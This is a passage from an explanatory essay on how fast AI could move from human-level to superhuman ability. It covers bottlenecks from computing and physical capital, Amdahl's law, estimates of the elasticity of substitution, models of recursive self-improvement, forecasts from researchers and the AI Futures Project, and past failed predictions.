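The number of workers would eventually limit output. In the second stage, robots replace workers and build more robots, and in the third, nanotechnology assembles products atom by atom. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, compared with every 28 years for an economy that grows by 2.5% a year. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss doubling times as short as a week, as well as how natural resources would limit growth.

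AI would need robots to do without people altogether. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI that runs its own factories, mines and chip plants, with robots to operate them, so that it could maintain itself and keep growing if every human died. This is a much later milestone than superhuman thinking, since an AI better than every human scientist could still depend on human electricians.

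### Energy, materials and manufacturing

The five technologies leave out much of what AI depends on. Chip factories need ultra-pure materials and some of the most complicated machines ever built, and data centres need power stations, transformers and cooling. Better sensors and networks would not make up for a shortage of any of these.

For superhuman thinking, though, AI needs enough of these things but doesn't need them to improve rapidly. A data centre works equally well on electricity from an old type of power station, provided a company can get the permits and equipment to connect it. A thousandfold improvement in software on existing chips would need no extra power. The omission therefore hardly affects the claim that a takeoff can begin with software.

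The objection is much stronger against the claim that five technologies are enough for a takeoff in physical production. To double the number of chips every year, AI would also have to double the supply of the metals, chemicals, machine tools, buildings and electricity that go into them, or use less of these per chip. With energy, materials and manufacturing added, the list covers most of heavy industry, so more than a few technologies would have to advance. AI might speed up all of these industries, but most of the work would move at the pace of construction.

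### What if the trends flatten?

Exponential trends often end. *Is the AI Singularity Coming?* (2024) points out that airliners have not become faster in 50 years and that the hydrogen economy never arrived. It argues that each technology needs its own detailed analysis, and notes that an AI able to rewrite its own code would still be limited by its hardware and the available training data.

Nordmann gives an example of how such forecasts go wrong. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute to a computer through a brain-machine interface, and by 2006 they could send 40. Enthusiasts extended the trend and expected communication as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that users had to concentrate intensely to send each bit, and that removing this difficulty would require a far better understanding of the brain. The trend measured the device's performance but not the user's effort, which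 was likely to become the limit.

Growth in new AI computing capacity has slowed since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, but AI has kept improving, partly because software has also improved.

AI could keep progressing if either training computation stopped growing or algorithms stopped improving, so long as the other trend continued. In a rough calculation where training computation grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective computation grows 15-fold a year, and a thousandfold gain takes about two and a half years. If algorithms stopped improving, the same gain would take a little over four years. If training computation stopped growing and algorithms somehow kept their pace, it would take a little over six, and in practice longer, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments than they had expected. AI could become superhuman at most cognitive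 work even if sensors and actuators stopped improving.

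## Would slower technologies hold back the fast ones?

Slow steps limit how much a fast technology can achieve. The limit is probably fairly loose for AI research, tighter for science that needs experiments and tightest for the physical economy. Optimists think the limit hardly matters. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes one who writes that "once models can automate AI research itself, that's enough", because automated researchers would then solve all the remaining bottlenecks. Whether they could depends on how well more thinking can make up for a shortage of other inputs.

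### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If a share p of the work runs s times faster, the whole runs 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster.

Suppose AI does 90% of a 100-day project 100 times faster, and the other 10% takes as long as before. The project now takes 10.9 days, about 9 times faster overall. The unchanged steps take up 92% of that time, up from 10%. Speeding up the AI's part even further could save at most another 0.9 days.

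The ceiling is therefore 1/(1 − p), which is 10 when a tenth of the work stays slow, 20 when a twentieth does and 100 when a hundredth does. Once AI is fast, taking over one more slow step helps much more than doing the fast steps faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes both effects in a model of AI research, where better technology gets more research out of each chip and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

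The same arithmetic applies to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) considers a system with two necessary processes, only one of which AI can improve. Progress is fast at first and then stalls, because the process AI can't improve soon uses nearly all the computing power.

Extra speed in one step can often make up, at least partly, for slowness in another, although Amdahl's law assumes it can't. For example, a researcher who thinks longer before an experiment may need fewer experiments.

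### How easily can one input replace another?

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function that has constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is output, such as the pace of research. K is the scarce input, such as computing power or physical capital, and L is AI labour. The weight a, between 0 and 1, measures the importance of K at the starting point. The exponent ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable, and the further ρ falls below zero, the less one can make up for a shortage of the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is below 1 whenever ρ is negative.

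Suppose K, L and Y all start at 1, K stays fixed and L grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero, and output can never exceed a^(1/ρ). If ρ is zero or positive, output has no upper limit. The table uses a = 0.5.

| ρ | σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
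| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 0.61 | 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | None |

Amdahl's law is the case where ρ is −1. With a = 0.1 and L = 100, the formula gives the same ninefold speed-up as before.

So a small change in ρ, from −0.5 to −0.2, raises the ceiling from 4 to 32. Yet the first tenfold increase in labour gives fairly similar results, 2.3 and 2.8. This makes ρ hard to infer from the early stages of a speed-up, when people would most like to know it.

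The ceiling also depends on computing's weight, a, which should equal computing's share of research costs if companies spend efficiently. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing leading models, so a would be about two thirds. The ceiling at ρ = −0.2 then falls from 32 to under 8. OpenAI's researchers, who would give up 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their computing power to keep the latest AI, were implicitly using a weight of about 0.6. But a company that can't buy all the chips or hire all the researchers it wants can't spend efficiently, so these weights are rough.

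### Measuring it for AI research

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate σ for AI companies. Whitfill and Wu collected yearly figures on staff, wages, computing power and its price for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which gave them 27 observations from various years between 2014 and 2024.

The method relies on the sharp fall in the price of computing relative to wages over those years. If computing can easily replace researchers, companies should respond by buying much more of it per employee. If it can't, the ratio should barely change. The percentage change in computing per employee for each 1% change in relative prices gives an estimate of σ.

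The first estimate of σ was 2.58, so computing and labour looked like good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models. Those models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that they couldn't do without the experiments. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

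The same 27 observations therefore imply either no ceiling at all or an immediate one, depending on what researchers are assumed to need. The first version has the better data. But if it were correct, allowing for the size of the largest models shouldn't have changed the estimate, and it changed it enormously. The first version is also somewhat fragile. In one check, a different way of calculating computing prices lowered σ to 0.89, just below the critical value of 1. (With a = 0.5, this implies a ceiling of about 325 times, so in practice it would hardly matter.)

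The data on research computing are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had almost none, so they assumed that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year. A later estimate for OpenAI in 2024 puts experiments at 90% of research and development computing and final training runs at 10%, a ratio 27 times higher than the one they assumed. A constant error would leave σ unchanged, but a change in the ratio over the decade would distort both estimates. It would distort the second one badly, because the assumption amounts to holding the number of large experiments constant.

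Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the September 2026 review by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. The review proposes giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. This would be expensive, so it also suggests asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both.

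Cunningham and colleagues also try a calculation that doesn't need σ. They estimate that AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips or staff if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made research at least 15% more productive. In spring 2026, after the index had risen roughly 16 points, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold uplift, or 9% a point, whereas 15% a point would have required a ninefold uplift. Even 9% is probably too high, since employees tend to overrate AI's help and labour is only one input to research. But the return per point seems to be rising, and the engineers' estimate predates the acceleration that METR reported in November.

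### Ways around scarce computing

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, calls the need for experiments that use a lot of computing power one of the strongest objections to a takeoff through software alone. Davidson replies that researchers can work around scarce computing by designing experiments more carefully, discarding weak ideas before testing them and learning from small models. A company that can trust results from models a thousandth of the full size can run a thousand experiments with the computing power needed for one full-size experiment.

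Human researchers already do this, so it raises the ceiling only if AI does it better. AI might, because it can practise predicting which small results will hold up at full size.

The record also partly supports Davidson. The computation used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year, while OpenAI's total computing power has grown about threefold. At those rates, the number of full-sized experiments the company can run falls by 40% a year. Algorithms have kept improving anyway, which would be surprising if progress depended strictly on full-sized experiments.

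On the other hand, many improvements seem to work only with a lot of computing power. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of the transformer, which brings large gains in big models but fairly small gains in small ones. All the evidence on how fast algorithms improve comes from years when computing power was growing quickly. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers might soon have algorithms that need more computing power than is available. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to huge models because companies were building them. If chips were scarce, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that need fewer.

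### Weak links in software

AI has sped up writing code more than any other part of AI research, and there is now good evidence on what happens to the steps that follow. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, so that few in the comparison group would be using the same tools privately.

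| AI tools in use | Rise in commits (saved sets of code changes) |
|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 40% |
| Also agents that work alongside the developer | 140% |
| Also agents that work alone | 180% |

With all three kinds of tool, the number of projects that developers worked on rose by only 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%. People still had to review the code, combine it with other changes and decide when it was ready. Demirer and colleagues estimate that σ between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage is 0.25, the lowest value in the table of ceilings. They also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in the total use of new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or users may take time to find them.

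A σ of 0.25 would be strong evidence against a takeoff if it applied fully to AI research, but it probably applies only in part. An AI company can use a better training program the day it works, without packaging it for the public or finding customers. The estimate also describes teams in which people checked most of what AI wrote. If AI becomes good enough to do the checking, that bottleneck goes away. Counting releases may also understate the gains, since one release can contain more improvements than before.

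For AI research, a speed-up of two to four times seems achievable even if computing is fairly hard to replace (ρ between −1 and −0.5). A hundredfold speed-up on today's chips would need ρ to be above about −0.15, and nobody has data good enough to tell whether it is. But companies keep adding chips, and the ceiling in the formula rises in proportion to computing power, K. If K grows 2.5-fold in a year, so does the ceiling. Scarce chips would therefore slow AI research to the pace at which companies can add computing power, which is still very fast by the standards of other industries.

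### Science that needs experiments

Scientists outside AI already report that the bottleneck is moving. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, spending all that time on equally useful research would raise output by about a fifth. But 44% said their main bottleneck had shifted over two years towards later stages such as physical experiments and data collection. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41% and shrunk for about 25%.

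Checking AI's work uses up some of the saved time. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it on checking. (The scientists came from online panels, so the survey may include too many heavy users of AI.)

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), a randomised trial, found a similar pattern. Researchers gave 400 social scientists free access to the coding agent Claude Code. Over the next six months, they began 14% more empirical projects than a control group but submitted or posted about as many papers. Six months is a short time to produce a social science paper, so some of those projects may still lead to publications. Access also increased the use of AI for data analysis only modestly, to 42% compared with 35% in the control group.

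The size of the bottleneck varies widely between fields. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) combines 207,000 research sessions with a survey and an economic model. According to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary, present AI could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science. If AI automated every step that isn't physical, output could rise 15- or 16-fold. These are scenarios, not forecasts. By Amdahl's law, a 16-fold ceiling means about 6% of the work is physical. Biology and chemistry have lower ceilings because laboratory work makes up much more of their research.

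Better thinking can replace some laboratory work. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Between 22% and 35% of the designs worked, compared with 10–15% in a typical project. A laboratory would therefore need to test about three to five designs for each success instead of seven to ten.

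Such savings apply to some steps much more than others. A drug still has to go through trials in people, and a better design doesn't shorten a five-year trial to one year. Automated laboratories could run more experiments at once, but James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that they can mostly do some kinds of chemistry, and that experiments on animals are much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also be very expensive.

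AI's most impressive results have come in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof in minutes. AI will probably make experimental science a few times faster at first, by improving the choice of experiments and speeding up analysis. Speeding it up much more would require many more laboratories, robots to run them, and a way to predict slow biological outcomes without waiting for them.

### The physical economy

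In *AI and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) argues that the whole economy is full of weak links, tasks that hold back output however well everything else goes. He points out that desktop computers now have 100 million times as many transistors as those people used in the 1970s, but people aren't 100 million times as productive. Somebody still has to decide which calculations are worth doing. Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

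Slower parts of the economy could sharply limit the gains from software. Software makes up about 2% of American output, so by Amdahl's law unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer (1/0.98 ≈ 1.02). This calculation is correct for more of the software that people already use, but it is a poor guide to AI that can do the work of an accountant or an engineer, because such AI takes over tasks from the other 98%.

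The important question is how fast machines take over those tasks. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) studies this with a model fitted to American economic history. It attributes about half of past growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). The main benefit came from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites one result from the paper, in which AI would raise output by only 4% by 2040 and any growth explosion would perhaps be detectable some time after 2100.

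Under different assumptions, the same model produces much faster growth, reaching 13% a year by 2040 in its fastest scenario, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The economy would then double in under six years, compared with 35 years at 2% growth. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30%, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. So weak links alone don't rule out very fast growth, but they delay it until machines can do nearly everything, including physical work.

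Even then, labour would need physical capital to work with. Suppose capital has a weight of one third, close to its usual share of income, and σ is 0.5. Unlimited AI labour and robots, using only today's factories, land and buildings, could then raise output at most threefold. The tenfold increase that *The Industrial Explosion* expects from AI-directed workers would need a σ of at least 0.68, or a lot of new capital, which takes time to build because factories, mines and power stations depend on each other and on permits. Physical growth could eventually become very fast, but probably years after AI research does.

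The dangers may come sooner. Jones notes that damaging a single weak link can do serious harm, so someone could use an AI that is superhuman only at software to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory while most of the economy still ran at its old pace.

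## How soon would superhuman AI follow human-level AI?

Superhuman AI would probably follow human-level AI within a few years. Recent forecasts tend to have medians of two years or less, though they leave a real chance of ten years or more. The gap depends mainly on whether AI that does AI research can keep speeding up that research, or whether improvements become so hard to find that progress slows again.

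### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make.

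The argument starts with a machine that is already superhuman, so it doesn't cover how long the step from human level would take. It also leaves out the size of each improvement. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that scores 10 points higher on some test, the successor designs one that scores 5 points higher still, the next gain is 2.5 points, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points.

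Good assumed a more capable machine than his argument needs. The machine only has to be skilled at designing AI, and it doesn't have to be better than people if there are enough copies of it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day and that a researcher's daily work takes an AI about 500,000. If AI matched expert researchers and needed no more computing power to run than it does today, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million of them, give or take a factor of ten. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. The 20 million would have to share the company's chips for experiments, so they wouldn't speed up research in proportion to their number.

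### When each doubling is quicker than the last

The equation that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used for a slowdown in computing power can also make Good's argument precise. A is again the level of AI software, here measured by how much work it gets out of a given stock of chips, but E now stands for research labour instead of computing power:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how research output responds to more researchers, and is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. As before, β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find.

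Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, E rises in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing E with A and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

If λ exceeds β, each doubling of A is quicker than the last, and if β is larger, each takes longer.

If λ − β = 0.2, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 0.87 times as long. All the doublings together take 1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + … ≈ 7.7 times as long as the first. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace of software progress, A becomes infinite in the model after just under three years.

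The table uses the same first doubling and shows how long it takes for progress to become ten times as fast.

| λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 57% | 10 months | 18-fold |
| 0.39 | 76% | 17 months | 370-fold |
| 0.2 | 87% | 31 months | 100,000-fold |
| 0.1 | 93% | 5 years | 10 billion-fold |
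| 0 | 100% | Never | – |
| −0.2 | 115% | Never | – |

When the acceleration is weak, software has to improve enormously before progress becomes much faster. Davidson and colleagues guessed that software has room for about a 10^12-fold improvement. With λ − β at 0.1, a tenfold speed-up would use most of that room, and progress might well hit some limit first.

### Why a real process would stop earlier

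No real technology becomes infinitely good, but an older version of the argument, which Hutter traces to Ray Solomonoff in 1985, also implies that one could. If AI systems doing research take two years to double computing speed, and they then run on the faster computers, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and infinitely many doublings are complete after four years. Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent this, though progress could still transform the world before it stopped.

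A more immediate limit is the time it takes to turn an idea into a better AI, which Ord (2026) calls the generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The equations above treat improvement as continuous, but real AI improves in steps because someone has to train and test each new version. Infinite growth in a finite time would take infinitely many steps, so the generation time would have to shrink rapidly towards zero, yet training a leading model can take three months or more.

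Ord expects the growth rate in an intelligence explosion to climb while AI takes over the research. Once the time between AI generations can't fall any further, growth would settle into a steady but much faster exponential. Progress would eventually level off, and the constraints of silicon chips or neural networks, or a lack of training data, might stop it well below the limits of intelligence itself.

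In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reply that training runs needn't stay so long. Better algorithms have made training and experiments more efficient, and further gains could shorten them. Companies can also improve a finished model repeatedly without training a new one. Ord accepts that generation times could fall a lot, but thinks each kind of improvement has some minimum time.

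The minimum generation time matters less for the arrival of superhuman AI than for the mathematics. A generation time of three months would rule out an overnight explosion but still allow four generations a year, each of which could be a large improvement. When Lifland and colleagues added retraining time to their model in 2026, its forecast takeoff became somewhat slower and the fastest takeoffs less likely.

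### Estimates of λ and β

The best-known estimates come from a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which used historical data on three subfields of AI research. Its central estimates of λ/β ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the last excludes a ratio below 1.

Across the subfields, λ averaged 1.40 and β averaged 1.01. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* puts these averages into the model and gets the 17 months in the table. After that, a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

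A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. The study measured labour crudely, by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield. Computing power was also growing quickly over the same years, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from more chips. If λ were 1 and the ratio stayed the same, λ − β would be 0.28, and the tenfold speed-up would take 23 months instead of 17.

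Other errors could make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and these have been large. They also treat a better AI researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones, but perhaps no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one.

Even a ratio above 1 may not be enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calculates separate returns for AI's efficiency and for its ability to take over more tasks. Both must exceed 1 for growth to speed up. Whitfill and Wu show that if computing power and labour are poor substitutes for each other, a software explosion requires ideas to get *easier* to find as software improves, which would be very unusual.

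AI software would have to be much easier to improve than most technology. For technology in general, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4. With those values in the feedback model, each doubling would take about three times as long as the one before.

The AI Futures Project used its December 2025 model to estimate whether better research taste alone could sustain an explosion. In the median case it would not, because each doubling of AI's effect on research would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings became faster. Lifland has since raised his estimate of how fast AI's taste improves, based on early results from a new test.

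These estimates make an accelerating software loop plausible, perhaps a little more likely than not, but they are much too uncertain to establish whether it would take one year or five.

### Forecasts of the gap

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents in 2012–13 to suppose that AI could do most jobs as well as a typical person, and to estimate how soon AI would greatly surpass *every* person in most professions. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and 75% within thirty. If the chance were the same each year, a median wait of 15 years would give almost exactly those two numbers.

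The groups disagreed more about this than about when human-level AI would arrive. Participants in the AGI conferences gave superintelligence a 90% chance of following within thirty years of human-level AI, while the most cited researchers gave it 50%. Nobody then had seen AI do much AI research, so most answers were probably guesses about how hard the remaining problems would be.

In 2006, Voss had made a bolder prediction, expecting a "firm take-off" lasting months rather than years. He rejected the idea that an AI able to learn for itself would become vastly superhuman within a day, because redesigning systems and building hardware take time.

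Davidson's 2023 model, which grew out of Cotra's work on biological anchors, replaced such guesses with a calculation. It assumes that AI's abilities depend on effective computation and simulates how quickly that computation would grow as AI took over more of the research. Davidson's median estimate was that it would take about three years to get from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. He thought superintelligence would probably follow in less than a year, but this estimate is less well supported because the model was built mainly to study the period before full automation.

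In 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how fast AI would improve once AI research is fully automated. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* gives about a 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. More chips would speed up progress further.

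The AI Futures Project has the most detailed forecasts and an exact definition of superintelligence. The AI must be twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the project's simulations, getting from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to superintelligence can take months, or much longer if the intelligence explosion stalls and further progress depends on getting more chips.

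Most of its published probabilities count from an earlier point, the full automation of coding. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance of superintelligence within one year of that point and 60% within three. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, he put the median wait at two years and the 80th percentile at ten. Human-level AI would probably arrive during this period, so the wait from human-level to superhuman AI should be shorter.

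Subtracting one median date from another is a poor way to estimate that wait. Lifland's median dates for automated coding and for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was 1.25 years. The figures differ because the wait for automated coding and the wait from then until TED-AI each have a small chance of being very long. Suppose two successive waits are each equally likely to last one, two or nine years, independently of each other. Each has a median of two years, but their total has a median of ten. The median dates of the two events are therefore eight years apart, although the median wait between them is two years.

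The project's forecasters also use their own judgement to adjust the model's results. Brendan Halstead, for example, shortens the longest takeoffs because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and building chips. But in a quarter of his simulations, he sets a minimum of six months between automated coding and TED-AI to allow for slow steps that nobody has thought of.

### Thorstad's objections

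The philosopher David Thorstad thinks an intelligence explosion, in which AI becomes many times more intelligent than the most intelligent human within years or months of starting to improve itself, is unlikely. *Summary* (Harris, 2024) lists Thorstad's main objections, and several AI forecasters argued with him in the comments.

One objection is that good ideas run out. Keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI replied that standard economic models predict accelerating growth even with strongly diminishing returns, if AI can do the work and growth pays for more AI. Thorstad answered that he had never called diminishing returns decisive, only one of several reasons to demand strong evidence for an explosion. He finds the existing arguments too weak.

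Moore's law is a poor example for his side. Each doubling of research inputs has brought roughly five doublings of computing per dollar, far more than the one that an explosion requires, though AI would have to supply the equipment as well as the labour.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources used to produce it. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but computers didn't become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance.

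However, the same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating means an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. Intelligence has no agreed unit, but the relevant quantity for an intelligence explosion is how much AI research speeds up, which companies can measure at least roughly.

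Physical constraints and bottlenecks are the last items on the list. One component that resists improvement could hold back the rest. A commenter replied that AI's inputs can partly make up for one another. If data are scarce, for example, researchers can look for algorithms that need less. The strength of this reply depends on how far one input can replace another, which nobody has measured well.

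Thorstad's best point is that an intelligence explosion requires sustained growth. David Chalmers had argued that a more intelligent designer can build a proportionately more intelligent machine, citing Alan Turing, who was somewhat more able than most people and helped to invent the computer. Thorstad replies that this shows at most that the proportion held at one time, whereas an explosion needs it to hold at every step. Evidence from a limited period, such as METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, can't fully answer him because it doesn't show that progress will keep getting faster.

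Superhuman AI requires only enough further progress to get well past the best humans, not growth that lasts for ever. Progress is unlikely to stop at human ability. Another commenter argued that people are probably close to the least intelligent beings that could design something smarter than themselves. AI passed the best human players of chess and Go without slowing down at their level. So even if Thorstad is right about the explosion, superhuman AI could arrive through ordinary progress some years after human-level AI.

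### How the gap depends on the scenario

The wait would be shortest if human-level AI arrived while chips were plentiful and AI was already doing much of the research. It would be much longer if the supply of chips and ideas had stalled. As an illustration, suppose superhuman AI takes a thousand times more effective computation than human-level AI, roughly the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Nobody knows the real figure, but if it were a million, every wait in the table would double.

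| When human-level AI arrives | Yearly growth in training computation | Yearly growth from software without AI's help | AI's effect on software progress | Time to superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs growing as now | 5-fold | 3-fold | 10 times as fast | 7 months |
| Inputs growing as now | 5-fold | 3-fold | 3 times as fast | 17 months |
| Inputs growing as now | 5-fold | 3-fold | None | 2.6 years |
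| Inputs stalled | None | 1.5-fold | 3 times as fast | 5.7 years |
| Inputs stalled | None | 1.5-fold | None | 17 years |

In the near scenario, human-level AI would arrive under conditions like those in the top two rows. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, early arrival also tends to come with a fast takeoff. About 17% of all the simulations had an acceleration at least as strong as in the *AI 2027* scenario, compared with 35% of those in which AI surpassed human programmers in 2027. If AI helps research a great deal before it reaches human level, it will probably continue to do so afterwards.

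A late arrival doesn't always mean a slow takeoff, as Daniel Kokotajlo points out in the same December 2025 update. If human-level AI takes thirty years because a necessary idea is missing, companies may keep building data centres in the meantime. Even if the world's stock of AI chips grew by only 40% a year after 2030, it would be more than 800 times as large by 2050. The researcher who found the idea could then run vast numbers of human-level AIs almost immediately. The first version would probably also use computing power wastefully, leaving easy improvements for those AIs to find.

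If human-level AI comes late because chips and algorithms have both nearly stopped improving, the bottom rows are a better guide, and superhuman AI could take another decade or two.

A deliberate halt could lead to either outcome. If governments banned advanced AI research but let companies keep making chips, takeoff could be faster once the ban ended than if research had never stopped. A halt that also limited the number of chips would avoid much of that risk.

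## How accurate have past forecasts been?

The best-known early forecasts predicted human-level AI decades too soon. Since about 2022 most forecasters have made the opposite mistake and expected AI's abilities to improve more slowly than they did. But people who expected AI to have replaced many workers by now have mostly been wrong.

### Early promises

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists this forecast along with several bolder ones.

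| Made in | Forecaster | Prediction | Due by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Simon and Newell | A computer is world chess champion | 1968 |
| 1965 | Simon | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1985 |
| 1965 | I. J. Good | An ultraintelligent machine exists | 2000 |
| 1967 | Marvin Minsky | The problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" | About 1997 |
| 1988 | Hans Moravec | Computers have humanlike abilities | About 2010 |

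All five deadlines passed without the predicted event. Good had said only that his outcome was more probable than not, so a single failure doesn't show that his estimate was unreasonable.

A list like this can contain only forecasts that were too early. Anyone who predicted in 1965 that human-level AI would arrive in 2100 can't be proved wrong until it arrives or 2100 passes. If it arrived in 2030, every forecast of a later date would be wrong, including most answers in the large surveys of researchers. The founders may also not have been typical of their field. When Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the 1970s, most apparently thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014.

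### Vinge's thirty years and Goertzel's birthday

Vernor Vinge told a NASA symposium in March 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Enthusiasts had been saying this for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030 (*Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, 1993).

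Vinge's thirty years ended in March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, and nobody had built a superhuman AI. His wider range, 2005 to 2030, has four years left. AI is now arguably superhuman at mathematics, but not at most other things. If he was wrong about the singularity, Vinge expected hardware improvements to level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the design work. That didn't happen, and the computing power that a dollar buys still doubles in under two years. A 25-year range is fairly easy to hit, but ending it in 2030 no longer looks unreasonable.

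Ben Goertzel's forecast of 8 December 2026, his 60th birthday, was more precise and less serious. The World Economic Forum reported his promise to delay human-level AI until then "just to have a great birthday party". As of 5 December, it had not arrived. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems. But it scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, according to figures collected by AGI Society. An AI that could do nearly all cognitive tasks should do better than that, though these scores aren't conclusive because there is no generally accepted test for AGI.

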